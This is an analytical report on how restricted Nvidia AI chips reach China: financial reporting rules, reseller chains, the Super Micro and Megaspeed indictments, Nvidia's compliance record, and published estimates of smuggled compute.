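American law requires several kinds of financial reports that could expose a hidden buyer. These reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury.

A business that receives more than $10,000 in cash, in one transaction or several related ones, must report it on Form 8300 within fifteen days. The form identifies the person who paid and anyone that person was acting for. Banks file a similar report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Splitting a payment to stay under the reporting threshold is a crime.

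A dealer who sold one H100 for $22,500 in banknotes would have to file the form. A shop that sold six RTX 4090s at the launch price would not, because the total of $9,594 is below the threshold. Lenovo would not have had to file one for a $10.8 million payment by wire, because a wire does not count as cash. The rule therefore covers a middle range of sales but misses the orders that matter most for computing power.

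A bank must generally file a suspicious-activity report if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that transactions of $5,000 or more involve illegal activity, whatever the form of payment. It has thirty days to file after detecting the activity, or sixty if it cannot identify a suspect, and it must not tell the customer about the report. Server makers and resellers have no equivalent duty.

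It is not publicly known whether Hao Global's bank filed a report. Press accounts of the investigation mention a tip and a misdeclared shipment, but the law keeps these reports confidential, so their absence from court papers is weak evidence that none was filed. A report also does not stop a payment, and Hsu passed on Fortune Global's $1.5 million within two days, long before a report on it would have been due.

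Banks and other firms file more than four million suspicious-activity reports a year, and an export enforcement agent has to find the few that concern chips. To make this easier, BIS and FinCEN issued their first joint alert in June 2022, which asked banks to look for evasion of the controls on Russia. In November 2023 they extended this to export controls worldwide and gave banks a keyword to put in their reports that BIS could search for. The keyword helps only if someone at the bank suspects an export violation, and an employee who takes the same payments for ordinary money laundering may file an adequate report without it.

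BIS issued guidance for banks in October 2024. The EAR already forbid anyone to finance a transaction involving controlled goods with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, and "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that it has or will. BIS recommends that banks check customers against its lists, ask exporters how they comply with the rules, and review past transactions for red flags before handling similar ones. It also wants banks to screen the parties to cross-border payments against certain lists in real time. New shell companies would pass this screening, just as they pass screening by sellers.

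### Trade on open account

In most international trade, the seller ships first and the buyer pays later by ordinary transfer, an arrangement known as open account. The bank sees who pays whom, how much and when, and perhaps an invoice number. It does not normally see the product, its classification, the consignee or the end user, so a payment for 60 baseboards looks much like a payment for office computers.

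A bank learns more if the buyer uses a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay once the seller presents certain documents. These usually include the invoice and the bill of lading, which describe the goods and name the recipient. The bank checks whether the documents agree with one another and with the letter, but it does not inspect the goods. The description "Sandkyan adapter groups" would have passed if every document used it.

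Comparing payments with export filings would be most useful. A company that receives millions from Asia and pays a server maker, but neither exports anything in its own name nor runs a data centre, should be questioned. The US government holds the filings but does not routinely collect records of wire transfers. FinCEN proposed in 2010 that banks report international transfers, but never adopted the rule. Canada and Australia require such reports.

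With them, American officials could have seen the foreign money arrive at Hao Global without waiting for a bank to become suspicious. They would still have had to distinguish it from many lawful payments to small trading companies, and to get records of Hao Global's domestic payments to Lenovo from its bank.

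## Resellers and pass-through buyers abroad

A supplier that asked Hao Global for its accounts would have found almost nothing in them. Most companies that trade in servers would pass such a check, because they have staff, warehouses, credit and real customers. They also buy hardware to resell, so if one of them acts as a pass-through buyer for a customer in China, the order looks much like its legitimate ones.

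### From Nvidia to the data centre

Nvidia designs chips, and foundries such as TSMC make them. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips, often already mounted on boards, to companies that build servers, such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo. The largest cloud companies can buy directly from these server makers. Smaller customers usually go through a distributor, which buys in bulk, or a reseller, which finds the customer and puts the order together. Resellers also sell to one another.

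| Company | Whom it sells to | What it normally knows | Where its knowledge stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Server builders, distributors | How many chips each of them bought, and who the biggest final customers are | The builders' smaller customers |
| Server builder | Cloud companies, distributors, resellers | The serial number of each machine and its first delivery address | The reseller's customer |
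| Distributor | Resellers | The reseller's credit and past orders | The reseller's customer |
| Reseller | Data centres, other resellers | The customer's name and address | What the customer does after delivery |
| Cloud company | People who rent computing power | The account name, the payments and how busy the machines are | Who is behind the account |

Resellers have a legitimate reason to withhold their customers' names, because a supplier that knows the customer can offer to sell to it directly. A reseller may therefore refuse to give a builder the name for reasons unrelated to China.

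A reseller that wants a discount on a large order often has to register the deal by telling the server builder who the customer is. But that name comes from the reseller, and the builder may never check that the servers reached that customer.

A builder may also hear from the user when something breaks. A warranty claim includes a serial number, which the builder can match to the original sale. If it sold the server to a firm in Kuala Lumpur and the request for a spare part comes from Shenzhen, it has good evidence of diversion. Anyone running diverted hardware can avoid detection this way by paying a local repair shop, so warranty claims mostly expose careless users.

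Smugglers can lengthen the chain on purpose. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* cites a person familiar with the trade who says that goods often pass through several jurisdictions and front companies to hide where they came from. An investigator tracing goods through three resellers in three countries needs three sets of records, and perhaps the help of three governments.

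Investigators can sometimes trace chips more easily by starting with the users in China. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, combined Chinese government records with corporate data and trade data from Southeast Asia. It identified three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutes. Records like these can show that a particular institute obtained a particular chip, but an investigator still has to work back through the sellers to find out which of them broke the law.

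The chain can also be short. ALX Solutions, the Californian company that allegedly named freight forwarders as the ultimate consignees, exported the chips itself. Earthmade Computer is also a Californian reseller, and prosecutors value the alleged scheme there at more than $300 million. A builder may see an order from such a reseller as an ordinary domestic sale. A foreign pass-through buyer faces more scrutiny, because the builder or its distributor is the exporter and has to decide whether the sale needs a licence.

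### Why sales by country do not show where the chips are

Nvidia's published revenue figures for Singapore look suspicious. According to The Economist, China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from about 22% before the first controls in 2022 to 13%. Over the same period, sales to Singapore more than doubled, to nearly 18% of the total, although the city has few end users.

These figures go by the customer's billing location, so they don't show that the missing Chinese sales moved to Singapore. In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia explained that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing, and that shipments there made up less than 2% of revenue.

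Suppose an American cloud company buys its hardware through a subsidiary in Singapore. The subsidiary orders $100 million worth of chips, a factory in Taiwan builds them into servers, and the servers go to Ohio. The arrangement is legal, and all $100 million counts as a sale to Singapore even though the chips never go there.

Billing figures can also hide diversion. Hao Global's first order, for 60 baseboards, was a sale by Lenovo to a customer in Texas, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A table of sales by billing country would not have revealed the diversion.

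Figures by shipping address would be better, but Nvidia ships many of its chips to server factories, so much of the data would show only where servers are built. The server builders' delivery records trace the hardware one step further, but in the Super Micro case they would have identified only the buyer, Company-1.

### Company-1

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men over sales by a server manufacturer that has since identified itself as Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

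The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a scheme built around a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call only Company-1. It allegedly worked like this:

1. Liaw and Chang, who dealt with brokers for customers in China, told executives at Company-1 which servers to order.
2. Company-1 ordered them in its own name. Its executives and the defendants prepared false records to show that it was the end user.
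3. Super Micro, which often assembled the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
4. A logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

If this is right, the purchase order, invoice and delivery address were accurate, since Company-1 did buy the servers and take delivery of them, and the lie was about who would use them. Any licence required for export to China became an issue only on the last leg, which Super Micro's shipping department had no part in.

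Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. The March announcement quantifies the diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers, about a fifth of the total, allegedly went to China. Much of the rest may have gone there too, since prosecutors describe the whole arrangement as a way of supplying Chinese customers. Press reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the value of the hardware that went to China, but prosecutors have not specifically alleged that amount.

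The smaller figure, $510 million, would buy about 1,275 eight-chip servers, with 10,200 chips in total, if each server cost $400,000, which is a rough guess. That is more than the roughly 7,000 chips that Alan Hao Hsu agreed to buy for Hao Global, and the $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China in about three weeks.

### How the orders got past compliance

As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds removed. Chang is also accused of working with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access, arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases. The leases were meant to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre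 space for everything it was buying.

A lease is weak proof of this, because the buyer can forge one or sign one with a friend. A power supply is harder to fake. At $400,000 a server, $2.5 billion would buy 6,250 servers. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about ten kilowatts, so all of them would need more than 60 megawatts, before cooling. A data centre of that size needs its own substation and a contract with the local utility, and anyone can drive past to see whether it has been built. An auditor could have called the utility instead of relying on the lease.

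Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of "dummy" servers, nonworking physical copies, at places where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. The real machines had already left for China. Some of the dummies stood in a rented warehouse for an audit that Super Micro carried out in August 2025.

The same warehouse deception was allegedly used again in December 2025, when the Commerce Department went to inspect the servers. Before the visit, Sun and another broker unpacked some of the replicas and used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they attached to the replicas and their boxes. They then packed the replicas into Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, Sun also made false statements to the Commerce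 officer during the inspection.

The replicas could deceive an inspector who only counted boxes and read their stickers, because that check doesn't show whether the servers inside are real. Switching on a few machines chosen at random would have exposed the replicas, since they did not work.

Storing the servers was also odd, because AI servers lose value as newer chips come out and earn nothing while they sit unused. A server delivered in May and still packed in December had cost its owner seven months of possible income. Some delay is normal when a data centre opens late, but a company with thousands of idle machines has little reason to keep ordering more. The compliance team could have refused further sales on those grounds, without proving that any servers had gone missing.

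### Super Micro's defence

Super Micro has not been charged, and it stressed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it was not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote to stakeholders that the three men had deceived the company and broken its policies. Liaw left the board, and the company cut ties with all three and appointed an acting chief compliance officer. The independent directors hired a law firm and a consultancy to review the conduct in the indictment and the wider compliance programme. In December the company blamed "three rogue individuals".

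The prosecutors' account partly supports the "rogue" description. It alleges that thousands of fake servers were built to deceive the compliance team, which would have been unnecessary if that team had been involved. But "rogue" is an odd word for a co-founder who sat on the board and ran business development. If the allegations are true, people whose job was to sell servers were able to get the compliance team's holds on those sales lifted. The directors' review should explain how, because a compliance hold gives little protection if the sales side can remove it.

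The case also shows why a seller's checks are not independent of the seller. A manager at the firm that employed the auditors allegedly helped Company-1, so it did not have to guess what they would want to see. An outside inspector with no share in the revenue would have been harder to prepare for. The Commerce inspection was presumably meant in part to provide such a check, although the brokers evidently knew it was coming.

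Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, covering conspiracies to break the export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March indictment had three counts against him. His plea makes it much harder to argue that there was no scheme, but it does not prove what Liaw or Chang did. Liaw is awaiting trial and denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Chang is a fugitive. The most serious charge carries up to twenty years in prison.

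### The orders allegedly placed for Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment that added a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman who owns several companies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the defendants diverted servers to China for customers that included Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

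Shao allegedly paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the servers' shipment to China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said Shao used his companies as a front to hide who the orders were for. Prosecutors say the customers included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military, and that one of Shao's companies develops parts for missile and radar systems.

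The most detailed allegation concerns events after Super Micro placed a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, Sun told Liaw that Super Micro did not sell to Megaspeed, which could not pass the compliance checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 Nvidia servers for Shao, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

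If that is true, the hold worked, but the seller's executive also learned from it which name to keep off the next order. A Japanese company would have attracted much less attention than Megaspeed, because Japan is a close American ally with a large technology industry and many Japanese firms have a use for a thousand servers.

The messages also suggest that Liaw and Shao knew each other well. Prosecutors published a photograph of them visiting a US manufacturer's office in California in early January 2025, some weeks before the hold. On about 1 April, Liaw allegedly thanked Shao for "bringing big business", and in July asked him to order 256 more servers quickly. This evidence does not prove that any particular machine went to China. But prosecutors say that one of the seller's most senior people knew the buyer's identity all along, although it is normally hidden from the seller.

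Shao's background would have been worth checking. Chinese corporate records show that he chairs Jiangsu Lettall Electronic, a company listed in Shanghai, and owns 36.23% of it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US accuses Chinese businessman of diverting Nvidia chips to China via Megaspeed*. Lettall runs AI computing services in China and Southeast Asia. It also owns 80% of a manufacturer of components for radar and missile systems, which resembles a company that the indictment describes without naming. The indictment does not name Lettall or accuse it of anything, and Reuters, which wrote the article, has not established that Lettall or its subsidiaries took part in the alleged diversion.

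A compliance officer could have found these public filings with Shao's name, but not with only the name of a Japanese company, because nothing on the order would have led to Shao.

### Are Company-1 and Megaspeed the same company?

Some headlines connect Megaspeed to a "$2.5 billion" scheme, which makes it easy to assume that Megaspeed is Company-1. The dates suggest otherwise.

| Date | Company-1 | Megaspeed |
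|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Buying servers from Super Micro | US authorities begin to investigate it |
| Late February 2025 | | Super Micro puts it on hold |
| Late April to mid-May 2025 | Allegedly passes on at least $510 million worth of servers to China | |
| June 2025 | | Nvidia puts it on its no-sell list |
| August 2025 | Super Micro audits its purchases | |
| December 2025 | Commerce inspects its purchases | |
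| December 2026 | | Prosecutors name it but do not charge it |

The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed from February 2025. Two months later, Super Micro was selling hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers to Company-1, and it was still auditing those purchases in August. It would make little sense to look for a Japanese company to order on Megaspeed's behalf if Megaspeed could order directly as Company-1.

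Company-1 and Megaspeed are almost certainly separate companies. Both appear in the indictment because the same men allegedly arranged the sales. The $2.5 billion is what Company-1 spent, so it cannot be taken as the value of hardware that passed through Megaspeed. Some of Company-1's servers may still have been for Megaspeed's customers, since the alleged scheme had several brokers and more than one buyer in China.

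### What a cloud company does with its servers

Unlike Janford Realtor and Hao Global, Megaspeed has an obvious use for the hardware. It rents out computing power, so a supplier would expect it to place a large order for Nvidia servers. The company describes its business as "legitimate and lawful", says it has procedures for complying with American export controls, and has begun an internal inquiry.

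A cloud company can supply Chinese users in several ways, which the public argument about Megaspeed tends to confuse. It could take delivery of servers in Malaysia and ship them to China, which is diversion and needs a licence. It could keep the servers in Malaysia and rent them over the internet to a customer in Beijing, which was generally lawful for most of this period, although Congress has become increasingly unhappy about it. Or it could have other companies buy servers that never enter its own data centres. The December indictment is mainly about the last arrangement.

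The obvious way to check the company is to compare the number of chips it has imported with the number installed in its data centres. If customs records show 50,000 chips and an inspector finds 20,000, someone has to account for the other 30,000. There may be a good reason they are not installed, such as an unfinished building, but the owner should be able to show the inspector the chips in storage.

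The comparison would detect a cloud company that imported servers and sent them on, but it would miss servers that a Japanese company or one of Shao's firms had ordered, because these would not appear among Megaspeed's imports. The allegations in the indictment could therefore be true even if every chip in Megaspeed's name were in its racks.

Counting chips would not show who uses them either. A data centre in Malaysia may have all its chips in place and be serving a film studio in Kuala Lumpur or an AI developer in Hangzhou. To find out, an inspector would also have to ask the cloud company for its account records.

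### What Nvidia knew

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025, about four months after Super Micro's hold. Because Nvidia mostly sells through other companies, the list works only if server builders and distributors follow it. The listing also has the same weakness as the hold: it covers only one name. In July, Liaw was allegedly asking Shao for another order.

The four months raise the question of whether Super Micro told Nvidia why Megaspeed had failed its checks. If it did, Nvidia was slow to act. If it did not, Nvidia may have kept supplying a customer that one of its largest server builders had already rejected. Either would be a reason for suppliers to routinely tell each other which customers they have refused. The alleged GPU Partnership group also tried again after a manufacturer turned it down.

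According to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, Nvidia's general defence is that it complies with the export rules and cannot see what happens to hardware after it leaves authorised channels. This defence is fairly convincing in the case of Company-1. Nvidia sold chips to Super Micro, a well-known American manufacturer, and the alleged deception took place among Super Micro's customers and staff. Nvidia would have needed to audit the buyer itself to discover the deception, and even Super Micro's own auditors were looking at replicas.

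The defence is less convincing for Megaspeed, which was important enough that Nvidia made its own decision about it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 at a hearing on export control oversight. He told lawmakers that week that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and promised to "get to the bottom" of whether it or its affiliates had. Five days later prosecutors unsealed the new indictment.

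The indictment and Huang's testimony can both be accurate, although several newspapers presented them as contradictory. Prosecutors rely heavily on private messages between Liaw, Sun and Shao, which Nvidia had no way of reading, and on orders that did not carry Megaspeed's name. Nvidia could therefore honestly report that it had found no evidence.

But the value of Huang's "no evidence" statement depends on how thoroughly Nvidia looked. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed eighteen months before the hearing, presumably for a reason, so it had plenty of time to ask Megaspeed for an inventory, compare it with sales records and follow up on anything missing. Huang's statement carries some weight if Nvidia did all this and everything matched, but not if it mostly waited for others to investigate. Nvidia has since told the Securities and Exchange Commission that its quarterly report will be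 late because it is examining possible export-control violations and reviewing its disclosures after the hearings.

### The charge of willful blindness

The senators were unwilling to accept this defence. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, asked whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit over several years, and of lying to the public and investors about sales to China.

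Lying requires knowledge, and nobody has publicly shown that Huang knew of any diversion. Blanche said on 6 December that the Justice Department had no evidence that he had broken the law. A more plausible criticism is willful blindness, which means strongly suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirming it. American law can treat someone who does this as having known.

Nvidia has a financial incentive not to investigate big customers thoroughly, because it earns the same from a chip whether the chip ends up in Johor or in Shenzhen, and an investigation can only reduce sales. Nvidia also had reasons to wonder about Megaspeed. In October 2025 the New York Times asked in a headline whether China was buying banned Nvidia chips, in an article about Megaspeed's chief executive and billions in sales. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed by then.

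That timing is the main argument against willful blindness, at least after June 2025. A company determined not to know would not have put a major customer on a no-sell list before newspapers reported the story. The period before the listing is harder to defend, when Megaspeed was buying and federal investigators were already looking at it. Whether Nvidia was willfully blind then depends on what its compliance staff had been told, what they asked, and whether anyone overruled them.

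The last of these is also why the committee asked about Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, who led Megaspeed until 2025. The indictment does not name her or accuse her of wrongdoing. The relationship matters for compliance as a conflict of interest, because staff may hesitate to turn down a customer whose head is close to their chief executive, even if nobody tells them to approve it. A company can deal with this by having the executive declare the relationship and giving the decision to somebody who does not report to him, but it can do neither while the relationship is secret.

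### What Commerce told Nvidia

The Commerce and Justice departments said in November 2026 that they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed until June 2025. How much blame Nvidia deserves for those sales depends partly on what officials told it.

If Commerce warned Nvidia in 2024 that it suspected Megaspeed of diversion, Nvidia's continued sales would be very hard to excuse. If Commerce only asked for sales records, Nvidia should have wondered why, though such a request is not a finding. If Commerce told Nvidia nothing, the company had only its own checks to go on, and the government bears some responsibility for the sales that followed. BIS did not need to wait for a criminal case, because it can notify an individual supplier that sales to a particular customer need a licence. In practice, such a notice would probably have stopped the sales.

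Officials have good reason to keep quiet, because a supplier that suddenly stops deliveries alerts the customer, who can then destroy records or move the hardware. The risk is greater when someone at the supplier is part of the scheme. According to prosecutors, a Super Micro board member was working with Shao, so a confidential warning to the company about Megaspeed might have reached the people it concerned.

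Keeping an investigation secret also has a drawback, because more servers can leave while it continues. The $510 million worth of hardware that Company-1 allegedly passed on went to China in about three weeks. If an investigation will take a year or more, the government needs to be fairly sure that what it will learn outweighs what it lets through.

Scott told Huang he would demand that Nvidia preserve all documents and correspondence about the matter. If that includes its correspondence with Commerce, the committee should be able to establish what officials asked about Megaspeed, when they asked, and what Nvidia answered.

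## Estimates of how much hardware has gone to unknown users

The criminal cases cover only the diversion that investigators have found, so a researcher estimating the total has to guess how much they missed. The researcher can start from the chips known to have left legitimate supply chains, or from the market in China, where sellers offer chips that were sent there without a licence.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second. An A100 counts for about a third of one, and a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, for about two and a half. The estimate excludes chips outside China that Chinese customers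 rent over the internet.

### Starting from the known cases

Epoch listed the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. These total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of the H100-equivalents: the Super Micro case, at 141,000, and the chips reportedly missing from Megaspeed's data centres, at 111,000. The Janford exports add 126.

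This total needs two corrections. Some of the allegations may be false or exaggerated, and much diversion never comes to light. A simplified version of the calculation is:

total = alleged amount × share that is accurate ÷ share that was detected

Epoch's middle value for accuracy is 80%, which reduces 282,000 to about 226,000. The total was about 2.26 million if investigators and journalists detected 10% of all diversion, and about 900,000 if they detected 25%. If they detected 80%, the two corrections cancel out and the total was again 282,000.

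The detection rate therefore affects the estimate more than any other input, but there is little evidence for its value. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, influenced by figures for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but tax authorities can measure what they usually miss by auditing taxpayers at random, whereas nobody inspects a random sample of chip buyers.

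The study also gives two ranges for the detection rate, 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note. The discrepancy mainly affects the low end of the estimated total, which would be 376,000 at a 60% rate instead of 282,000 at 80%.

Epoch's median from this method is 530,000, well below the 900,000 in the simplified version, mainly because Epoch discounts the two largest cases separately. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro's servers went to China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did. Using the midpoints of those ranges lowers the alleged total to about 191,000 and the result of the same calculation to about 610,000. The rest of the gap probably comes from the simulation, which draws random values for each input thousands of times instead of multiplying midpoints.

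### Counting the sellers in China

Selling these chips is legal in China, so vendors can advertise and reporters can find them. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors that claimed to have the chips, and the New York Times counted nearly 100 stores that did. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

Epoch AI estimates the total by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale, which suits ranges this wide, are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in all. Because some buyers import chips without a vendor, Epoch assumes that vendors sell about 82% of the chips, which raises the total to around 146,000.

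The lowest values for both inputs would give an estimate of fewer than 8,000 chips, and the highest would give 1.8 million. The same chip could also be counted twice if vendors buy from each other.

For 2025, Epoch widened the range to 20–200 vendors because reporters had counted them less often. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when the United States blocked the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips reached China in those months, almost $400 million through one seller, Gate of the Era. Over the two years, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

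Epoch then averages random draws from the two methods, giving more weight to the known cases because indictments give specific quantities. Despite this weighting, the combined median is 660,000, closer to the other method's median of 700,000 than to the known cases' 530,000, because both distributions have a long tail of high values. A draw can be a million above the median but not a million below it, so high draws raise the average more than low ones reduce it.

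Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the errors in the two methods are unrelated. Both methods rely on some of the same newspaper investigations, so their errors are partly related and the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range. Epoch calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000, but that is too strong, since its own interval leaves about a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000.

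### Two earlier estimates

In 2023, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would reach China illegally in 2024, even if smugglers made a concerted effort. After the press investigations of 2024, they raised their median estimate for that year to 140,000 chips in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

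Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If every listing had that much, the total would be 98,400 chips. But many sellers gave no figure, and some listings were probably fake, so Grunewald and Fist treat the search mainly as evidence that the market exists.

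*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, uses the CNAS figure for 2024 and its own simulation for 2025. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents. The yearly medians need not add up to the median for the two years combined.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, as Epoch AI converts it | 103,000 | – | – | 13,000 to 599,000 (2024 only) |
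| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The first two figures for 2024 differ because ChinaTalk counts every smuggled chip as an H100, although the CNAS model includes many older A100s. For 2025, Epoch assumes more chips than ChinaTalk and a larger share of Blackwells.

The estimates agree fairly well, but this is only weak evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk starts from the CNAS figure and Epoch's count of sellers is partly based on the CNAS model. A single case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Super Micro charges.

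Customs records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared the two countries' records of their server trade. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Smuggling would explain the gap well, since a smuggler has a reason to mislead Malaysian customs but much less reason to mislead China's. Some of the gap may have an innocent cause, such as Malaysia recording goods as exports to Singapore or Hong Kong. If the full $3.2 billion gap consisted of eight-chip servers at roughly $400,000 each, it would represent 64,000 chips. That figure is compatible with all three estimates because it covers only one route.

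### Which findings would change the count

Court cases can change the estimates. Hao Global's owner agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips, but Epoch counts only the 1,776 that probably reached China, according to the plea deal. Proportionally similar corrections to the two largest cases would change the total far more. The next table repeats the simplified calculation, with 80% accuracy and 25% detection, for different findings about those two cases.

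| Finding | Alleged amount after case discounts | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Both cases still open (midpoints) | 191,000 | 610,000 |
| All $2.5 billion worth of Company-1's servers went to China | 227,000 | 725,000 |
| Only the $510 million worth from spring 2025 did | 114,000 | 365,000 |
| None of Megaspeed's chips are missing | 136,000 | 435,000 |

The $510 million outcome looks unlikely. Epoch quotes the indictment as alleging that "most of the servers" Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. But a guilty verdict might not settle the amount, because a jury can convict on conspiracy without deciding how many servers crossed a border. Another plea agreement or shipping records shown at the trial would be more useful.

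The Megaspeed figure has become less certain since April. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of at least 136,000 imported chips. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not said how many were in those warehouses. Nvidia also told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which say they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. A list of serial numbers and locations that an outsider could check would settle most of these questions without a trial.

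Grunewald relays a report in The Information that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head, helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China. The report is based on two people who know Huang. Epoch's list does not include this allegation, which involves more chips than the entire list, though some may already be counted in cases there.

If the claim proved true, anyone adding the 240,000 chips to the alleged total should also raise the detection rate. Dividing by 25% again would be a mistake, because at that rate Epoch already assumes three undetected chips for every detected one, and most of the newly discovered chips would have been among the undetected chips it had already counted. The estimated total should rise much only if the case was larger than anyone expected to find.

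### The buyers named in Chinese records

None of these totals show who has the chips. Chinese public bodies often publish their tenders and contracts, which researchers can search for restricted hardware. For a New York Times investigation in 2024, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers. Some of the organisations in the documents were on the Entity List.

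C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* covers contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million, often as part of large orders for many products. In the clearest example, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-owned institute under the industry ministry, awarded a contract for four A100s to a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

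C4ADS's other examples are less clear-cut. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, but it had not yet awarded the contract. Minzu University bought a facial-recognition server for its classrooms, but C4ADS does not specify the chip. The restricted item at Peking University's health science centre was networking equipment.

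*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), an analysis of more than 3,800 military and government records for the data company WireScreen, traced 374 companies, some of them shell companies. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*, relaying the New York Times, reports about 500 instances of military units seeking Nvidia hardware. The units' work included simulated nuclear explosions, war games and cyberattacks. These records go back to 2019, before the A100 or any general chip controls existed, and a unit that sought a chip did not necessarily get one.

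Even a completed contract does not prove that a chip was smuggled, because China legally imported A100s until October 2022 and A800s until October 2023, and a supplier could still be selling old stock. A contract for an H100 is much stronger evidence, because exporters have needed a licence to send H100s to China since before the chip was widely available. WireScreen reports that Tsinghua University awarded contracts for H100s as well as A100s between November 2025 and May 2026.

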